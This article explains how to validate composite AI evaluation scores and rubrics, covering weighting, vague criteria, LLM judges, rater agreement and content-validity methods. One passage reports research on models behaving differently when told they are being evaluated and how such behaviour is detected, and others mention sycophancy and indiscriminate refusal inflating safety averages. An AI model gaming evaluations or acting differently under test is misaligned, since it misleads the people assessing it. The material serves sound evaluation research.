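# Validating composite AI evaluation scores built from vaguely defined criteria

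## What a composite score is and how vague criteria enter it

A composite score is one number that combines ratings on several criteria. Statisticians have long used such scores to compare countries on qualities that no single measurement captures, such as competitiveness or sustainable development. In artificial intelligence (AI), evaluators now use them to compare companies, models and individual answers. The construct is the quality that a score's makers want to measure, such as safety practice or medical competence. To measure it, they write a rubric, which is a list of things to look for, called criteria. A rater then gives a rating on each criterion.

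AI evaluators use composite scores mainly in three kinds of evaluation. Company scorecards grade developers on their conduct. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Rubric-graded evaluations, the subject of *Autorubric* (2026), mark a model's answers to open-ended questions that have no answer key. Capability indices combine a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score.

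The rater may be a person or a machine. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that rates outputs against a rubric. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes such judges as cheap substitutes for human raters and notes proposals to use them also in scientific peer review, student grading and hiring.

People have long disagreed about whether to combine ratings at all. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both sides without settling the dispute. Aggregators think a single summary figure captures something real and attracts the attention of the press and policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at the list of separate indicators because they regard the weights as arbitrary, and the handbook acknowledges that a composite can hide a serious failing on one dimension.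 The handbook's motto for its first step, "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", applies to both camps, since a rating published separately is still bad if nobody knows what its criterion means.

### The weighted average, and three invented systems

The usual way to combine ratings is a weighted average:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here xᵢ is the rating on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. Because the weights sum to 1 and none is negative, S stays on the same scale as the ratings.

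In this invented example, raters mark three AI systems out of 100 on each of four criteria. The last column gives each criterion a weight of 0.25.

| System | Accuracy | Refusal of harmful requests | Honesty about uncertainty | Responsible manner | Composite score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 72.5 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 80 | 70 | 68.75 |

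For A, the sum is 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 90 = 75. A ranks first, B second and C third.

Under this formula, a high rating on one criterion can offset a low rating on another. A has the lowest honesty rating of the three systems, but its 90 for responsible manner more than offsets this. Some other rules, such as taking the lowest rating, do not allow this. Uncertainty in a rating xᵢ also carries into S, multiplied by its weight wᵢ. A ten-point change in the "responsible manner" rating therefore changes the composite score by 2.5 points, which is A's entire lead over B.

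The weights in a composite score can decide which answer wins even when nobody disputes the ratings. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of how to get to campus. The rubric has four criteria, which any rater can check in seconds: naming two travel options, mentioning cost, picking a single option, and staying within twelve words. The longer answer meets the first two and the shorter answer meets the last two. If the first two criteria carry weights of 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the shorter answer wins by the same margin. A rubric that lists these criteria without weights therefore doesn't determine which answer wins.

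*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) argues that many LLM evaluation systems treat a rubric as a flat list of criteria and don't specify how to combine the separate judgments. An LLM judge may then combine them in its own way without disclosing it. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact results for pairs of answers on five pass-or-fail criteria, and told them to withhold a verdict whenever each answer beat the other on at least one criterion. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the order was swapped, that answer had won on more criteria, which amounts to weighting the criteria equally. Models with reasoning switched on almost stopped doing this (2 violations in 9,720 judgments), so failure to follow a stated rule looks fixable, but better reasoning cannot recover a trade-off that nobody wrote into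 the rubric.

### Three ways in which a criterion is ill-defined

A criterion is ill-defined when its wording lets competent raters with the same evidence give different ratings without error. A rater who overlooks a page of the evidence has made an error, and better training will help. But two raters who interpret "honesty" in different, sensible ways can give scores 20 points apart without either making an error. Each has used an admissible reading, which is a way of making the criterion precise that is consistent with its wording and purpose. For example, "never states a falsehood" is an admissible reading of honesty, but "is polite" is not.

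*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scheme from the social sciences. Researchers begin with a background concept in all its possible meanings, narrow it to a precise definition, turn the definition into a scoring procedure and use the procedure to produce scores. An ill-defined criterion is one that nobody finished narrowing, so each rater has to finish it alone. A criterion can be ill-defined in three ways.

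Some criteria use words that everyone understands but that have no clear cut-off for when they apply. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this vagueness and use "tall" as their example, since no particular height makes a person tall. In a safety rubric, "adequate safeguards" is vague in the same way, because two raters can agree on exactly which safeguards a company uses and still disagree on whether they suffice. Similarly, two raters can agree that a model solves 60% of a set of coding tasks but disagree on whether that counts as "strong programming ability".

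Some criteria are vague because one word has several meanings, so raters differ over which quality they are rating. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity and give the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Honest", a common case in safety rubrics, can mean that a model avoids false statements, admits uncertainty, or volunteers facts the user would want to know. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

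For a capability example, Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers had LLM judges rate "fluency" in SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. The original annotators were told to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later team told its judge to consider grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, and to give the top score only to summaries that are easy to follow. Another team gave no definition. A summary made of correct but disconnected sentences could score well under the original instructions and badly under the first later team's, yet all of these teams would report the result as fluency.

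A criterion can have a clear definition but no stated standard of evidence. Suppose a safety rubric gives a company credit for "robust testing" and defines robust as several weeks of attack by skilled outsiders. One rater accepts the company's own statement that the testing took place, another wants a published report, and a third requires confirmation from the outsiders. Their scores can differ even though they agree on the meaning and the cut-off and have the same file. The capability criterion "demonstrated medical competence" has the same gap, because exam questions, simulated consultations and a trial with real patients could all count as demonstrations.

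A single phrase can have more than one of these faults. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that "harmful" is still vague even when it is defined as emotional harm, so a definition can remove the ambiguity without resolving the borderline cases. "Responsible manner", the fourth criterion of the invented example, has all three faults. It could refer to a cautious tone, to warnings, or to useful advice on acting safely. It has no threshold, and it doesn't specify whether raters should look at ten sample answers or at the developer's description of the system.

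*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced LLM benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which summarises that review, more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or none. *Autorubric* reports disagreement on 21.5% of 2,793 judgments on individual criteria. The rate was 27.9% for criteria that call for critical analysis, such as an assessment of strengths and limitations, which is a modest difference in the expected direction. Criteria with a quantitative threshold had a higher rate, 36.7%, but there were only 30 such judgments, too few to rely on. *Autorubric* sorted the criteria by keyword and does not claim that rewriting them would raise agreement.

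LLM judges make ill-defined criteria harder to notice. Human raters who disagree over a word will often argue about it, which exposes the problem, whereas a judge model just returns a rating. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the debate people would normally have about it. Their example is OpenAI's rubric for having a judge model grade ChatGPT's answers for political bias. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which different political traditions understand differently, so the judge has to pick a meaning to produce a score.

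### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. Validity is how well evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from the score. Measurement specialists in education and psychology judge validity for a particular interpretation and use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Their common reference is the *Testing Standards*, published jointly by NCME and two other American associations. Chehbouni and colleagues say that random error, which makes results vary from one attempt to the next, reduces reliability, and that systematic error, which pushes results in one direction, reduces validity.

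A score can easily be reliable without being valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is consistent but doesn't measure temperature. The paper tested seven LLM judges for a similar problem by asking them whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some claims were edited only in style or clause order, which should not have affected the verdict. Other edits, identified by human annotators, changed the substance enough that the verdict should have changed, for example by extending a result about one river basin to all basins. With every judge set to be at least 90% consistent, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the substantive ones. Checking consistency alone would have missed this failure. The test covers a single construct, and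 judges may do better on others.

Agreement between several judges is no safeguard either. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of AI agents working in teams. The study was meant to measure falsehoods that an agent asserts, but its judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, so it counted a hallucination against an agent that correctly reported a teammate's mistake. The labels of three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them in the original way, because the judges had been given the wrong question.

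Vague criteria make this failure more likely, because the quickest way to reduce disagreement among raters is to impose one reading. Suppose the makers of the invented score told raters to count the warnings in each answer and enter the count as "responsible manner". Raters would agree much more often, but the score would now reward warnings, and it would be no clearer whether a system that gives many warnings behaves responsibly.

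Reliability still matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it necessary but insufficient, which is the standard view and seems right for a score that ranks systems. But low agreement on a vague criterion is hard to classify as either random or systematic error. A rater who takes "responsible" to mean "cautious" will do so every time, so the error, if it is one, is systematic within each rater and looks random only across the panel. Adding raters averages out lapses of attention, but when raters interpret the criterion differently, the average may match none of their interpretations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues go further and argue that such splits can reflect several defensible positions. They cite work by He and colleagues, in which a panel of judge models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models and disagreed in 85% of scenarios over what counts as "humanity's benefit".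 Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that unanimity there would have been more worrying, since it would have hidden a real choice.

### Is "A is best" a finding?

The scores of 75 for A and 72.5 for B are simple arithmetic, but "A is best" is a much larger claim. Each system leads on at least one of the four criteria: A on accuracy and responsible manner, B on refusal of harmful requests, and C on honesty about uncertainty. Calling A best means assuming that these criteria cover what matters and that they matter equally. Equal weights are as much a choice as any others, as Pan and colleagues point out, even though they look neutral.

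A scored 90 on responsible manner, 25 points above B. This is the widest gap in the table, on the criterion whose meaning is least settled. If a stricter reading of the criterion took ten points off every system, all three composite scores would fall by 2.5 and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking could change only if a different reading moved the systems' scores by different amounts, which could well happen here. Perhaps A adds many warnings to its answers, and the raters treated warnings as the sign of responsibility. Raters who looked for practical advice on acting safely might have scored B above A. The table doesn't show which reading the raters used, or whether they all used the same one.

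## Stating the claim the score must support, and the evidence that would test it

Validation starts by stating what readers will conclude from the score. "A is best" is too vague to test. A more testable claim is "A gives safer medical advice to the public than B or C, so a health service should choose A". This specifies a quality, a setting and a decision, and it could be wrong about any of them. For example, A could be the best of the three at exam questions but give the worst advice to patients who leave out symptoms.

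The claim to test should be the one readers will draw from the score, even if the score's makers would defend only a narrower one. BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, includes some questions whose text supplies the answer, but only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, nevertheless reported results on these unambiguous questions as a safety metric. The problem is milder for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. *Measuring what Matters* judges it generally valid for performance on grade-school maths, but asks for more clarity when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning".

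Validity applies to a particular use of a score, so specialists treat it as an argument. Samuel Messick gave the influential account of this view in 1989, and Michael Kane made it practical in 2013. In Kane's approach, evaluators write out the steps from the observed performance to the decision, then look for the weakest one. For the invented example, the steps might be as follows.

| Step | Claim | What would break it |
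|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A's answers earn 75 under this rubric and B's earn 72.5 | Competent raters reverse the two on the same answers |
| Generalisation | A would still lead with other raters and other questions | The lead disappears in a fresh sample |
| Extrapolation | A advises real patients more safely than B | B's users come to less harm |
| Decision | The health service should choose A | This service depends most on honesty about uncertainty, where A is weakest |

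Measuring agreement between raters helps test the scoring step and partly tests generalisation, but it doesn't test extrapolation, which is usually the step readers care about.

Many benchmark papers give no evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers, drawn from 46,114 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut the 46,114 to 2,189, a small language model screened out irrelevant papers, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand to arrive at the 445. Of these, 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, though the standard was generous, and an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions could count. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of similar phenomena, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic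 setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

I wouldn't rely on the review's exact percentages, because its coding has a reliability problem. Two people independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also had to judge whether a definition is "contested", which is itself a vague criterion.

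### Symptoms or ingredients

The relevant evidence depends on how the criteria relate to the construct. In a reflective measure, the criteria are effects of one underlying quality. In a ten-question arithmetic test, for example, a pupil's skill produces all ten answers, so pupils who do well on one question tend to do well on the others, and a teacher can swap one question for a similar one without changing what the test measures.

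In a formative measure, the criteria together make up the quality being measured. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding ratings of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. Citing a 1991 paper by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox, they point out that such criteria need not correlate. Dropping one, such as breathing from the Apgar score, changes what the score measures.

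*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) recommends deciding between the two by looking at the direction of causation, at whether the criteria are interchangeable and vary together, and at how they relate to outside factors. It leaves the decision to the judgement of researchers and subject experts. Correlations alone can't settle it, because ingredients sometimes correlate too. It helps to imagine improving one criterion and nothing else, such as a company starting to guard its model files properly. Anyone who thinks this change alone improves the company's safety practice is treating security as an ingredient.

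Most composite safety scores look formative to me on this test, because a developer can improve a model's refusal of harmful requests without making it more accurate. Within a single criterion, though, the reflective model often fits. For example, an AI model's responses to fifty harmful prompts are nearly interchangeable signs of one tendency to refuse. So a validator may need to treat one score as reflective within its criteria and formative across them.

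Evidence suggests that "safety" is not one underlying quality. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Using the 134 models with complete data, they looked for the smallest number of hidden traits that would explain the differences between models. A single trait explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three traits explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Two of the benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other, and at between -0.67 and -0.77 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An average of all eight therefore combines different traits, and because most of the eight reward refusal, a model can raise its average by refusing indiscriminately.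 The researchers say they can't cleanly decide between two and three traits, and the trait names are also less certain.

Formative measures are controversial. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) acknowledge in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* that they hold a minority position. Bollen (2011), in *Evaluating Effect, Composite, and Causal Indicators in Structural Equation Models*, separates causal indicators, which influence a quality that exists apart from them, from composite indicators, which only add up to a total. He argues that validity matters mainly for causal indicators. This makes sense, because if "safety practice" just means the total of 37 indicators, the total measures it by definition. But a published index still needs to be validated, because readers take its total to indicate something else, such as the chance of a serious accident.

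### What internal consistency can show

Test makers often report Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient of internal consistency. For k criteria,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ_T²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of the ratings on criterion i and σ_T² is the variance of the totals. If the criteria rise and fall together, the totals vary much more than the separate criteria would suggest, and α approaches 1.

In the invented example, the variances of the four criteria are 108.3, 58.3, 100 and 175, which add up to 441.7. The totals are 300, 290 and 275, with a variance of 158.3. So α = 4/3 × (1 − 441.7/158.3), or about -2.4. Three systems are far too few for a serious estimate, but α is negative here because accuracy and honesty about uncertainty correlate at -0.96. This is strong evidence against the score if the four criteria are supposed to be symptoms of one quality, but it's no objection if they are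 ingredients, because the accurate system and the honest system may be different systems.

A high α can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because α rises with the number of criteria. When all criteria have the same variance, α equals kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of criteria and r is the average correlation between them. With r = 0.2, four criteria give an α of 0.50, but 37 criteria give 0.90. For a reflective measure, 0.90 does support the score because the total is fairly stable, although more than one quality may lie behind it. For a formative measure, it shows little, since several criteria may duplicate each other, or raters who admired a company may have marked it up on everything. A high α also doesn't show that the scorecard includes every necessary criterion. A scorecard that left out security might well have a higher α than one that included it.

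The same mistake can cause harm when someone uses correlations to decide which criteria to remove from a rubric. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a benchmark's sum score captures everything relevant about a test taker. It derives from this that a single trait underlies all the items, and so treats items that correlate negatively with the rest as more likely to be invalid. That's reasonable for a set of maths questions, but in the invented score it would flag honesty about uncertainty, the only criterion on which C leads.

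### Agreement with other measures of the same thing

Convergent evidence is agreement between the score and another measure of the same construct, preferably one that uses a different method. A weak correlation counts against the score.

Desai and colleagues ran this test on a large scale, collecting results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They discarded eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable and grouped the rest by the concept each claims to measure. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, consistently ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks that shared a label such as refusal, bias or safety detection often did not, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. The researchers decline to call these benchmarks badly made, since "bias" may cover several distinct things. I think that's fair to the benchmarks, but if two bias benchmarks rank models differently,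 neither result supports a claim that one model is less biased unless the claim specifies the kind of bias.

High agreement between two measures can also mislead, because the measures may share a method. Desai and colleagues used shared concept and shared scoring format together to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to whether an LLM judge did the scoring, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept effect disappeared. Two scores may therefore agree because LLM judges produced both, just as two company scorecards may agree because both teams read the same public documents.

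Small samples also make correlations imprecise. A correlation of 0.5 across nine companies has a 95% confidence interval of roughly -0.25 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be weakly negative or strongly positive. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that tests correlate only when their range of difficulty produces enough variation among those who take them. A safety score could therefore correlate strongly with another measure across all models but weakly across the five best, so a validator should compute the correlation for the group that readers want to compare.

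### Low correlation with what the score should not measure

Discriminant evidence shows that a score is not mostly measuring something else. For safety scores, the obvious alternative is general capability, and *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, made this a standard concern. They computed the first principal component of 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, the single weighted combination of results along which the models vary most. It captured 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

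Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both figures are higher than the average correlation between capability benchmarks, 0.675, so these two looked much like capability tests. Benchmarks built on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had correlations between -0.28 and -0.43. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion back, had a correlation of -0.67, which means more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

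One of their cases bears directly on the criterion "honesty about uncertainty". Suppose raters score it with the Brier score, a common measure of error in stated confidence, where lower is better. If c is the confidence a model states and p is the share of answers given at that confidence that are right, then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Only the (p − c)² part of the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence p and accuracy c, concerns honesty. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly honest, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims certainty is overconfident, yet gets a much better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 (lower is better). Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, compared with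 0.20 for a measure that keeps only the honesty part.

The evidence that should count against a score depends on the claim the score is used to support. If the claim is "this model makes fewer dangerous mistakes", a high correlation between the score and capability doesn't refute it, because more capable models may in fact make fewer. The same correlation does count against the claim "this company's safety work made the model safer", since a bigger model might have gotten the same score without any safety work. A low correlation proves little by itself, as Ren and colleagues say, since a useless benchmark would have one too.

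Later work mostly supports the finding but complicates the method. Desai and colleagues tested newer models and also found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, though the correlation with capability is negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ was closer to the reasoning benchmarks than to the other bias benchmarks. This may be because BBQ items require reasoning. Told only that Maria and John go to the gym together, a model must recognise that nobody can say who is strong, and a model that reasons poorly may pick John without any prejudice. But they also found that capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, hardly differ in how they rank models. They did find a clean separation between refusal and over-refusal (the rejection of harmless requests),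 as the makers of over-refusal benchmarks intended.

The measure of capability is also open to question. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark results is often a proxy for a model's size. If so, a score's correlation with capability may partly reflect size, and a validator should check size or training compute separately. Naming such factors after seeing the data is risky too. *AI Cartography* (2026) mentions an analysis in which a supposed "general knowledge" factor mattered eight times more for a pronoun puzzle than for a general knowledge test. It recommends writing down the expected structure before testing whether the data fit.

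For the invented score, I would check accuracy and answer length first. If longer answers get higher ratings for responsible manner regardless of content, A may lead because its answers are longer.

### Prediction of later outcomes

The most persuasive evidence for a safety score would be that it predicts later outcomes in the world. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that safety evaluation "has barely scratched the surface" of the convergent and predictive evidence that consequential claims need. Kearns's model is better than the existing alternatives at predicting results on benchmarks it was not fitted to, but those results are not outcomes in the world.

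A proper study would record the scores, then later count something people care about, such as harmful answers per million conversations. The score fails if high-scoring models do no better than low-scoring ones on that outcome, or if something easier to obtain, such as the model's release date, predicts it just as well.

Testing a score against real incidents is hard in practice. A heavily used system will have more incidents than a little-used one, and a company that investigates its own failures will report more of them. Serious incidents are also rare, so a difference between three at one company and one at another could easily be due to chance. A validator who can't wait for real outcomes could instead use an independent attack exercise, carried out after the scores are final by people who haven't seen them.

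### Cases whose order people know beforehand

Sometimes people can agree which of two systems should score higher before anyone rates them. For example, a copy of a system with an added instruction never to express doubt should score lower than the original on honesty about uncertainty. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the criterion, the raters or the sample of questions. Passing this test is only weak support for the score, because the case is easy.

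These cases also help answer the objection that a safety score has nothing to be right or wrong about, because nobody knows how safe any AI system truly is. Desai and colleagues raise a version of this objection when they note that the traditional convergent test compares a new measure with a validated one, and that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated. Their solution is to compare each benchmark with its whole group. This improves on a single comparison, but a group can share a fault, as the effect of LLM judges shows.

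You can test an instrument without knowing the true value of what it measures. For example, you can test a bathroom scale without knowing your weight by stepping on it, picking up a one-kilogram bag of sugar and checking that the reading rises by a kilogram. Similarly, you can test an AI evaluation score by planting a known defect in a system and checking whether the score changes.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did something similar to test a method for catching models that behave differently under evaluation. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, on either every question or only selected ones. Their statistic, which flags improbable patterns of answers, caught 90% to 97% of the selective cases but only 35% of the cases where the instruction covered every question, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A second check, against each model's earlier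 results, caught most of the rest. The researchers could calculate these rates without knowing how safe any of the models was. The blanket instruction also raised the models' estimated ability on the safety benchmark, although the researchers learned nothing from it about how the models behave outside a test. They acknowledge that a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

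This reply still holds when criteria are vague, but only for pairs whose order is the same under every admissible reading, because the people who choose the cases have to agree on the order. For example, a system that tells a patient to double a dangerous dose is less responsible than one that sends the patient to a pharmacist, whether "responsible" means cautious, full of warnings or practically helpful. If nobody can find such a pair for a criterion, it's doubtful that the criterion means anything definite enough to rate. The order of A and B, however, depends on what "responsible manner" means, so no number of clear cases will show that a lead of 2.5 points is real. To test that lead, the validator has to go back to the wording of the criteria and can use planted defects again, this time in the rubric.

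## Checking each criterion before it is used

A validator should review a rubric's wording before scoring begins, because it's hard to judge a criterion fairly once you know who gains from it. In the invented example, A leads because of its high rating for "responsible manner", so any later change to that criterion is also a decision about whether A wins. A reviewer who has seen only the rubric and its purpose can't deliberately or accidentally favour A.

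The reviewer asks five questions about each criterion. Is it essential to the quality the score is meant to measure? Does it cover only one thing? Does it specify what evidence raters should use? Does another criterion already cover it? If two raters disagree about it, can they resolve it by anything other than taste? "Responsible manner" may well be essential, but it mixes caution, warnings and practical advice, doesn't specify any evidence, and leaves raters to set the cut-off by taste.

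Duplicate criteria can change the result. Suppose the makers of the invented score add "says when it is unsure" to a rubric that already has "honesty about uncertainty", and each system's rating on the new criterion matches its rating on the old one. With five equal weights, A scores (80 + 70 + 60 + 60 + 90)/5 = 72 and B scores (75 + 80 + 70 + 70 + 65)/5 = 72. The duplicate removes A's lead without adding any information about either system.

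### Asking a panel what is essential

In 1975, C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to find out whether a criterion is essential. Each member of a panel of experts labels it "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio (CVR) is then

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who chose "essential". The ratio is 1 if everyone chose it, 0 if exactly half did, and -1 if nobody did. If four of five clinicians call "honesty about uncertainty" essential, its CVR is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6.

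A CVR of 0.6 from only five experts is weak evidence that a criterion is essential. If they all voted by tossing coins, at least four would vote "essential" about 19% of the time. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated how many votes a criterion needs to keep that probability at or below 5%. With five experts, all five must agree, and with ten, nine must. With 15 experts, 12 votes are enough, which is also a CVR of 0.6. A published CVR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the panel. Even with these thresholds, some criteria in a long rubric may pass by luck. If five coin-tossing experts voted on 37 criteria, about one criterion would get all five votes.

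Summaries of the votes for a whole rubric need the same care. *The content validity index* (2006) found that nurse researchers used two methods to summarise experts' ratings of relevance, often without saying which. One method averages the share of experts who endorse each item, and the other takes the share of items that every expert endorses. If a rubric has four criteria, and all five experts endorse three of them but only four experts endorse the other, the first method gives 0.95 and the second gives 0.75.

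Lawshe's method discards criteria that get too few votes, which is risky when the criteria make up the construct. A low content validity ratio (CVR) is a good reason to ask the dissenters why they voted as they did, but not to delete the criterion automatically.

The bigger problem for vague criteria is that a high CVR can be misleading. Ten clinicians might all call "responsible manner" essential, some thinking of caution and others of practical advice. The CVR would be 1 even though they had endorsed different things. Asking each expert to write down what the criterion means before voting would reveal the disagreement with little extra work.

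### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed checklist, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), built from 85 rubrics and 255 expert annotations. Three experts first wrote free-form critiques of a batch of rubrics, and a language model grouped their complaints into candidate defects. The experts then revised the list over further batches until new rubrics revealed no new types of defect. The examples below are invented and concern a rubric that rates medical advice.

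| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A word of praise or blame has no anchor | "The advice is responsible" |
| Ungrounded verification | Raters must check a fact but have no reference or procedure | "Doses are correct", with no dosing guide |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements, with no partial credit | "Accurate, cautious and easy to follow" |
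| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | Nothing on when to seek urgent care |
| Rigid | The item is stricter or narrower than the task | "Uses the words 'consult your doctor'" |
| Redundant criteria | Two items score the same behaviour | "Admits uncertainty" and "says when it is unsure" |
| Hackability | Padding earns top marks | "Contains at least five warnings" |
| Misaligned | The item scores the wrong thing | "Persuades the patient to agree" |
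| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh the main one | Layout 40%, correct dose 5% |

Aich and colleagues class subjective language, ungrounded verification and bundling as reliability problems, because these make ratings hard to reproduce. They class the other six as content validity problems. Content validity is how well the criteria cover what the rubric is for.

Each defect has decision rules. A subjective word is acceptable if the rubric anchors it with a threshold, a checklist or examples. For instance, "a professional email" is fine if the rubric defines it as one with a greeting, a sign-off and no insults. "All facts are true" counts as ungrounded because a rater can't tell how many facts to check, which sources to trust, or what to do when sources conflict. To find hackable rubrics, a reviewer considers whether a poor answer could easily get full marks. To find duplicates,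 the reviewer removes one criterion and sees whether anything goes unrated. Criteria can be related without being duplicates. Code has to compile before it can pass its tests, for example, but compiling and passing are separate achievements. The removal test suits composite safety scores better than a search for high correlations, since two components can correlate without being the same thing.

Labelling real criteria with this kind of checklist is harder than the definitions suggest. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models label the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, which physicians wrote for rating answers to clinicians' questions. The models used an earlier version of the checklist, with eight failure modes, from *RIFT* by Qi, Dickens and colleagues. One model, GPT-5.4, flagged 40.7% of the criteria as subjective and 29.6% as non-atomic.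 When at least three of the five models had to agree, the figures fell to 16.4% and 11.3%.

The models also disagreed about which criteria were defective. For each defect, their average agreement was between 0.08 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same models agreed much more, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether an answer met a criterion. This makes sense because the checklist of defects is itself a rubric with vague terms. A criterion counts as subjective if its makers have not "sufficiently" anchored it, and as rigid if it is "unnecessarily" strict. A defect rate from a single model is therefore weak evidence of how bad a rubric is, though the flagged criteria may still be worth reading.

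Some defects are easier to find with a text search than with a language model. In MentalHealthBench, a set of criteria for mental-health conversations, 643 criteria contain "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". A language model, GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged only 42 of these as non-atomic, meaning that they bundle several requirements together. Yet when the same model and a second one audited a sample of the 643, each classified 91% as real bundles. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that not every bundle is a mistake, because the writer may have meant that any one of several actions earns full credit. The only way to find out is to ask the writer.

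### Planting defects in sound rubrics

The judges' disagreement doesn't show which of them was right. Aich and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the defects themselves. They started with 60 rubrics written by human experts: 30 from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and 30 from Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. They made eight damaged versions of each rubric, each with a different defect in half the criteria, which produced 480 rubrics. For 15 of the tasks, they also made versions with a quarter and with three-quarters of the criteria damaged, which added 240 for a total of 720. They tested the ninth defect, bad weighting, in a separate experiment because it leaves the text unchanged.

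GPT-5.5 then took 17 measurements of each rubric, including its average CVR, the share of criteria central to the task, and the similarity between criteria. To calculate the CVR, GPT-5.5 wrote five expert profiles for each task and voted as each expert. For a review of ambulance heart-attack cases, for example, the panel was a medical director, a paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor.

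A simple statistical classifier used the changes in the 17 measurements to identify the planted defect in 75.0% of the 480 rubrics, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It was tested only on tasks it had not been trained on. Claude Opus 4.8, given the task and the rubric and asked to name the defect directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

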